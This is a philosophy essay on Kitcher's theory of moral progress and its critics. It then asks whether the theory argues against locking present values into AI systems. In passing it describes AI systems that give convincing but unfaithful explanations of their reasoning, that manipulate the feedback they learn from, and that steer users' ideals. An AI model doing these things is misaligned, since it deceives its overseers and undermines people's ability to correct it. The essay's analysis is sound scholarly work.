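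Kitcher's remedy is for a society to check from time to time, even when nobody has complained, whether it can justify treating some ideals and ambitions as unsuitable for certain groups. People decide which restrictions to examine first by estimating how much suffering and confinement each would be causing if the usual beliefs behind it were mistaken. Testini says Kitcher's main tool for this is the kind of social experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed in the nineteenth century, when they challenged Victorian beliefs about women. Such experiments are needed because a society cannot learn what women are able to do by observing only what it already allows them to do.

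The First World War provided an unplanned experiment of this sort. Kellogg describes how American women entered the workforce in large numbers and undercut the claim that they were too fragile or mentally unfit. The amendment that gave them the vote became law in August 1920. Kitcher proposes that societies run such tests deliberately.

### Conversation and power

The women's vote also supports an objection to Kitcher's whole approach. In "The Limits of Conversation", a comment printed in Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, Srinivasan writes that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which dominant groups used power against others, who eventually seized some of it. Rahel Jaeggi, another commentator, also thinks progress comes at least partly through social struggle, in response to deep structural crises.

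Kitcher grants most of this. Testini quotes him as saying that struggles for power, including violent ones, were central to causing his three main examples. Kitcher wants to find reforms that would make such violence less necessary. In the abstract of a 2022 lecture, *A method for moral progress*, he says he wants moral progress to become "less chancy and less bloody". He adds in the book that history alone cannot show how far peaceful means can take people.

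Testini thinks this reply leaves out everything between calm discussion and violence, such as strikes of conscience, boycotts, sit-ins and marches. Kitcher does mention protest, but mainly as a way to show that something may be wrong, and he then relies on the conversation to resolve the problem. Testini objects that people sometimes know what is wrong and still don't act. According to several historians, defenders of slavery in the British Parliament argued mostly from economic necessity and admitted that the practice was morally troubling. If so, the abolitionists needed to make Parliament act on a conclusion many of its members had already reached.

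Kellogg thinks neither conversation nor the seizure of power explains how people change fixed preferences. He points to assisted dying in the United States, where conflict changed the terms of the discussion, which then went further than it had before. For years the two sides argued about autonomy and the right to life. In his account, it took the conviction of the doctor Jack Kevorkian in 1999 to move the debate beyond whether such a death was suicide or homicide. Many places have since permitted assisted death under special conditions.

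Kitcher's reply is sound if the ideal conversation is only a standard for judging results. Suffragists could win the vote through pressure, and their victory would still be progress if people in a fair conversation would have endorsed it and kept endorsing it. But Kitcher also offers the conversation as a method, and a method has to work on people who would rather not use it. He has no good account of what makes powerful people take part, and judging by his own examples, it is often the pressure his critics describe.

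### A society without complaints

Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, raises a different problem, which would remain even if everyone were willing to talk. Lane borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between imperfect and pure procedures. A criminal trial is imperfect because the defendant is in fact either guilty or not, and the verdict can be wrong. In a fair lottery, which is pure, nobody deserves the prize beforehand, and the winner is entitled to it only because the draw was fair. Lane reads democratic contractualism as pure in this sense, so that a change is progress solely because of the procedure that produces it.

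Kitcher says that a society in extreme false consciousness, where nobody objects to the limits on women's lives, should review those limits anyway. Lane asks what could make this an obligation if no standard exists outside the procedure.

Part of the answer might be that its members have false beliefs about ordinary facts. They may think that male rule is natural or serves everyone's interests. They may think women are too unintelligent to educate, without noticing that women seem unintelligent because they haven't been educated. Lane accepts that Kitcher can deal with these errors, because Kitcher requires participants in the conversation to be well informed.

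The harder case is a belief that seems obviously justified but came from a bad process, such as generations of deference to men. Lane argues that a bad origin doesn't by itself discredit a belief. Some women might learn how they acquired their ideals and decide they would have chosen them anyway. A realist could say that the process was unlikely to lead to the moral truth, but Kitcher doesn't believe there is a moral truth to reach. He could say that people in a fair conversation would condemn the process, but they might still endorse the ideals it produced.

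Buchanan has argued elsewhere that too much deference is dangerous because it can lead people into moral error later. Lane replies that this argument doesn't help Kitcher either. If progress consists only in following the procedure, people who follow it cannot go wrong, whatever beliefs they start from. Kitcher also allows that different societies can make progress along different paths, so he cannot call one path mistaken merely because it leads somewhere unfamiliar.

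Lane concludes that Kitcher must either accept that a society without complaints has no duty to change or appeal to a standard outside the procedure, which would make the procedure imperfect, like a trial. Lane thinks there are good reasons to accept the first option. People almost always find out that something is morally wrong because someone tells them, and Lane thinks it would be silly to expect them to keep deliberating just to be safe. On this view, women who did see the limits on them as a problem were held back by exclusion, not false consciousness. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, similarly argues that Jaeggi's process-based account cannot support judgments of progress without favouring liberal values.

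Kitcher has a better reply than Lane allows. Well-informed people would know that groups have put up with restrictions for generations and that many of their members have flourished once the restrictions were lifted. They would therefore have reason to treat silence as poor evidence that all is well. This ordinary inference from past cases requires no moral facts, and it makes occasional review seem sensible even when no one has complained.

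This reply would not work for a society with no such cases to learn from, because it could not make the inference. The participants must also care about confinement that nobody has yet complained of. If Kitcher requires them to, he is relying on a standard that the conversation did not produce. He should probably accept this and give up the pure version of the theory. He could still reject moral realism, because the standard would be the relief of suffering and confinement, which people can recognise without detecting moral facts. O'Connor and colleagues would rightly say that this is simply a value that he and many of his readers share.

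### Does the procedure make progress matter?

Lane also doubts that a procedure alone can explain why moral progress is important. Alphabetizing a bookshelf is an improvement of sorts, but nobody would rank it with the abolition of slavery. On a theory with an independent standard, abolition matters more because it removed a great wrong, whereas Kitcher has to explain the difference through the need that the procedure serves.

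He traces that need to the troubles of the early bands, where Lane faces the same ambiguity that Buchanan found in the original function. Lane's solution draws on a footnote in which Kitcher calls the invention of morality "socially progressive" and says that it made moral progress possible. Elsewhere Kitcher understands social progress as more people living good lives. For him, a good life follows a plan that the person has freely chosen, that aims largely to help others flourish, and that has some success.

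Lane thinks this makes morality a means to other things. People would value fair discussion because their own plans go better in a society that has it, which is a prudential reason even if those plans are kind. People who try to act well usually think they are trying to do what is right, and Lane sees no sign that they are trying to reduce altruism failures. If Kitcher is correct about what they are doing, much ordinary moral talk is mistaken. Kitcher once criticised the biologist E. O. Wilson for giving certain desires priority without saying by what standard, and Lane thinks Kitcher now does the same.

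Kitcher could answer that asking what matters in itself is a bad question, and that he has replaced it with a better one about what will always matter to people. Lane replies that this is an improvement only for someone who already judges moral questions by people's interests. But Lane can settle the dispute only by appealing to intuition, which is weak evidence against a philosopher who wants to revise some intuitions. A practice's origin also doesn't determine the reasons of those who take part in it. An abolitionist can care about a slave for the slave's own sake, even if people first made moral rules to keep their bands from breaking up.

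Lane remains hopeful about pure procedures and suggests building on joint projects. Money and marriage exist because people create them through shared practices, and perhaps moral facts come about in the same way. But people also created the legal status of a slave this way. Collective acceptance can explain how such a status comes to exist, but Lane would still need the fair conversation, with its commitment to equality, to explain why abolishing it was an improvement.

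## Whether this view gives a reason not to fix present values in AI systems

Value lock-in is the entrenchment of one set of values so that correcting them later is very hard or impossible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how AI could cause it. Developers must choose which values a powerful system will pursue, and they will leave out some that people only later come to see as important. For example, a system built in 2026 might give too little weight to the welfare of digital minds. If people notice the mistake in 2050, the system may already dominate government decisions, and they may be unable to change it.

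Values could also become locked in without anyone deciding to fix them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a loop in which chatbots learn people's opinions, repeat them to users who take them for independent advice, and then learn them again. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means the other's opinion counts as much as one's own. People mistake their own opinions, repeated by the AI, for new evidence. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, their observations still outweigh this effect and everyone reaches the right answer. If it is above 1, the repeated opinions outweigh the observations, and the probability of reaching the right answer is zero. With 100 people, this happens when both weights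 are just over 0.1.

The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 people and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in their messages were. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test, though they don't know why and call the evidence preliminary. Variety can also fall without lock-in. Opinion about slavery became less varied as people came to agree that it was wrong, and Kitcher counts that as progress.

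### The realist's reason

Moral realists have a reason to oppose locking present values into AI systems, because present moral beliefs are probably partly false and locking them in would make the errors permanent. Past societies accepted things that people now find monstrous, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right.

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) discusses another reason for doubt. Suppose someone learns that she believes baobab trees are native to Australia only because she took a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill because it favoured values that helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were true. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely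 controversial, but point out that even an unsound one could affect how confident developers should be in their moral views.

Kitcher cannot argue this way. He can agree that many present moral beliefs are probably false, because he expects few rules to survive all further progress. But on his definition, a belief is false because people would drop the matching rule as they made progress, so its falsity can't also be their reason for dropping the rule. The evolutionary argument has little force for him either, since he never thought that moral beliefs tracked independent facts. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette. Showing that table manners came from people's attitudes couldn't debunk them, because those attitudes determine the rules.

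Realism can also make lock-in look less dangerous. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral truths, and an AI system is a genuine moral agent able to track them, it will follow them even if its designers gave it the wrong list of values. The paper compares this to mathematics, where a human and an extraterrestrial who follow a correct proof reach the same result. On Kitcher's view, however, an AI system reasoning alone would have no moral facts to find, so a mistake can be corrected only while the people it affects can still object and get it changed.

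### What Kitcher could say instead

Kitcher does not seem to have written about fixing values in AI systems. His long interview in The Inequality Podcast's *Philip Kitcher Transcript* (2026) covers inequality, foreign aid, climate change and schools, but not this. Hermann reports in Justice Everywhere that Kitcher thinks technology could help people hold the conversations that lead to moral change. He also liked her suggestion of using it for social experiments, provided that all participants gave informed consent. Any argument from his view against fixing present values therefore has to apply his general account of progress.

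Kitcher's account treats moral rules as solutions to problems, and solutions can stop working when circumstances change. AI systems may speed this up by changing the circumstances. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of consent. Developers train an assistant to get a user's approval before it does anything important. Users then come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still asks for approval, but asking no longer protects anyone.

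Another reason is that values fixed today would come mostly from people who are already listened to. In the BBVA Foundation's *Philip Kitcher, XVII Premio Fronteras del Conocimiento en Humanidades* (2025), Kitcher says that his three main examples of progress began when a few scattered people came to understand the lives of others in a new way. At that stage most people still disagree with them. If developers had trained a system on colonial opinion in 1750, it would have treated Woolman's doubts about slavery as eccentric. Future generations would have no say either, and people today can only guess what they would object to.

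Freezing the values in AI systems would also stop the testing that shows whether a change is progress. Kitcher defines progress by what people *would* keep, so a freeze could not turn a good rule into a bad one. But it would remove the best evidence about which rules are good. When people keep a rule, that is some evidence that it works, but only if their machines leave them free to drop it.

An early attempt to prevent lock-in shows why this matters. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, wanted AI systems to learn how human values change over time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. They then set three tasks:

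- In PG-Follow, an AI system has to keep its values close to those of each century as it arrives.
- In PG-Predict, it has to anticipate the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, its answers also influence the model standing in for people, and the researchers check whether that model still moves towards the values of later centuries.

Methods that updated to the current century's preferences did best on some tests, and methods that projected future preferences did best on others. The researchers call these results exploratory.

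They also describe their approach as value-neutral, but PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve reward closeness to later values, whatever those are. A system that anticipated the return of slavery to the New World would earn credit just as one that anticipated abolition would. The texts are also a problem, because they are books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches, nearly all in English, and enslaved people had little chance to write any of them. Kitcher would want to know why people gave up a value and who had a say in giving it up, and we can't learn either from the later date alone.

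Kitcher's case against lock-in gives people who are very well suited by present arrangements no reason to oppose it. Buchanan found the same limit in Kitcher's account of progress.

### Norms that look safe to fix

A developer could accept all of this and still want to fix a few norms that people have tested for a very long time. Honesty is the best candidate, since Kitcher argues that people would always have reason to keep it. Fixing it also has a practical advantage, because a system that any clever user could talk out of honesty would be dangerous.

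Kitcher can accept most of this. A system can hold firm against its users while society keeps the power to retrain it, and values are locked in only if society loses that power. But the rules that pass his test are vague, and developers need something more precise. Spizzirri imagines a system trained to be transparent, which its developers take to mean explaining its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. The developers had no reason to distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones when they wrote the rule. They would probably lose little by fixing "be honest", but they would have to leave its interpretation open, and most of the hard questions are about interpretation.

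Even a good norm may have side effects once it is built into machines. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people whose AI systems commit them to cooperating. This reassures people who are willing to cooperate if others do, so cooperation rises at first. But selfish people gain more from the arrangement, so their share of the population grows, and eventually nobody uses the moral AI. Cooperation may last if people can refuse to deal with one another. This is a theoretical model of cooperation and doesn't directly address honesty, but it gives a reason to check how a fixed norm affects the people who live with it.

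Under Kitcher's pluralism, societies can keep improving whether they rank duties to parents above free choice or below it. This creates a different difficulty, because it is unclear what anyone would lose if developers built one of these rankings into every AI system.

Kitcher has to concede that fixing one ranking would lose no moral truth, since he thinks neither is true. But people who live by the other ranking could fairly complain that AI systems were working against commitments they had built their lives around. The argument for fixing one also relies on the two traditions being equally good in his sense, and nobody can know that today, because it depends on how each would fare through an indefinite series of future changes.

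Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, make pluralism central to their approach to AI. They borrow an image from another pragmatist, Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt rather than to getting a clearer view of some deep truth. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics given enough time and information, and worry that AI built on this assumption will provoke resistance and destabilise institutions. They would give AI systems more information about the settings in which the systems work, let communities shape the systems they use, keep the systems learning from feedback, and divide control among many authorities.

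Much of this fits Kitcher's account. He also thinks of morality as a social technology, and he would welcome their question, "How can we live together?" But he asks more of a society than they do. In their account, a social arrangement can hold because people think it legitimate, the state enforces it, it serves powerful interests, or people follow it out of habit. Kitcher would also ask whom the arrangement leaves out, since a society can hold together for centuries while several of its communities keep women at home.

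Kitcher would partly disagree with *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) for a similar reason. He could accept its warning that any fixed morality for AI would treat one passing moral outlook as universal. But the paper also holds that moral systems are only ever functional in a particular context, whereas Kitcher counts abolition as an improvement, not just a better fit with its time.

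### A society whose AI advisers restrict women

AI that shapes people's ideals is a harder problem for Kitcher, because his method starts from complaints. A community could give every child an AI tutor and every adult an AI adviser, all of which teach that women belong at home or in a few caring jobs. A girl who asks about becoming a surgeon gets kind, detailed advice about nursing. Her mother, who grew up with the same tutor, is pleased. Her father wants her to be happy, so he asks his own adviser, which tells him that nurses are more contented than the few women who became surgeons. Two generations later, nobody complains about the limits on women's work.

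Kitcher would call this false consciousness and recommend his periodic review. But the reviewers would depend on the advisers at every step. They would ask the advisers what women are able to do. They would also need examples of women who had lived differently, but few such women would remain nearby, and the advisers would choose which history people read. The reviewers could try educating some girls with a different tutor, but only with the informed consent of families who had trusted the advisers all their lives. The conversation could include everybody and be full of sympathy, yet still endorse the restrictions.

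Leibo and colleagues consider a related worry, that AI systems could become powerful enough to manipulate the feedback they are supposed to learn from. They propose decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they don't explain how to build it. It might not help here anyway, because the women are sincere when they say they are content.

Kitcher can still object if the advisers give false information. If they teach that women make poor surgeons, the participants are not well informed, whatever they believe about themselves, and the conversation does not meet his conditions for a good one. But if the advisers admit that women make excellent surgeons and teach only that a life at home is better, Lane's argument applies, because the women might learn where their ideals came from and still choose them.

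To object to this version, Kitcher needs a view about how people should come by their ideals, and he has one. He told the BBVA Foundation that he got the idea from John Stuart Mill that people should shape their own lives and not have them prescribed by race, caste, class or sex. He also said that people need to understand themselves and their options well enough to find their own path. He said on The Inequality Podcast that education should help children discover what interests them and what they are suited to do. The tutors fail by this standard even if every girl is happy. But the standard did not come from the community's own conversation, and the community might reject it.

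Kitcher's account is more useful before a community has been raised by a uniform set of AI advisers than afterwards. People today know that many women flourished once restrictions were lifted, and they can foresee that such advisers might keep their grandchildren from learning this. They therefore have a reason, which people raised by the advisers may never come across, to keep several independent sources of advice, preserve historical records that no single system controls, and make sure that people can retrain the advisers.

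### Is openness a fixed value too?

Someone who wants to keep values open to revision seems to be fixing at least one value, openness to revision. This problem came up in an online exchange about *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares wanted the future to be great "on its own terms" and argued that the builders of powerful AI should not lock in the moral opinions of anyone alive today. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs.

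One commenter asked what this could mean unless goodness existed apart from human judgement. A defender of the post replied that the present is good on its own terms, and not on the Romans' terms, because the Romans were unable to lock in their values. The defender said we can say this, and say the same about the future, without believing in a mysterious essence of goodness. The commenter answered that the present has no terms of its own, only people who judge it. The commenter added that there are many ways to let values develop, most of them bad, and that anyone who picks one relies on their own values. The commenter thought this was fine as long as nobody called the choice neutral.

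Kitcher gives the defender a better argument than the one in the exchange. Without appealing to any goodness beyond human life, the defender can say that Romans failed to respond to the people they enslaved, and that locking slavery in would have left that problem unsolved. But the commenter is right about neutrality, and the point applies to Kitcher too, because a conversation in which everyone counts as an equal already favors equality over a caste system.

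Soares also hoped that it would not matter who handed the future over to a good process of reflection, because the process would lead to the same outcome. Kitcher cannot share this hope, since he thinks societies can make progress along different paths. An early decision about whose interests count, including whether animals' do, could therefore permanently affect the outcome.

Kitcher can still keep the fixed part small. The method itself can change, as his own account of progress did between 2011 and 2021, but people affected by a value must remain able to complain about it and get it changed. If a society could vote this ability away, a fair vote might lead to lock-in. Preventing such a vote would mean that people today bind their descendants. Kitcher should accept this, because it takes away one option from later generations, whereas lock-in could take away their power to correct any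 of their other mistakes.

Spizzirri reaches a similar position from different premises, including Hume's point about "is" and "ought". He accepts giving AI systems values, since every government and moral outlook works with some stated values. He argues that the danger begins when those values stop changing in response to what they govern. He applies this to Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow written principles.

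By that test, a company that still revises its principles in light of experience has not locked anything in. Kitcher would also ask who can make the company revise them. If only its own staff can, most people affected by the system have no more say than Virginia Minor had in the Supreme Court. Spizzirri thinks fixed values are often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, but that the risk grows as systems act more independently. He leaves open whether anyone can build an independent system whose values keep developing well.
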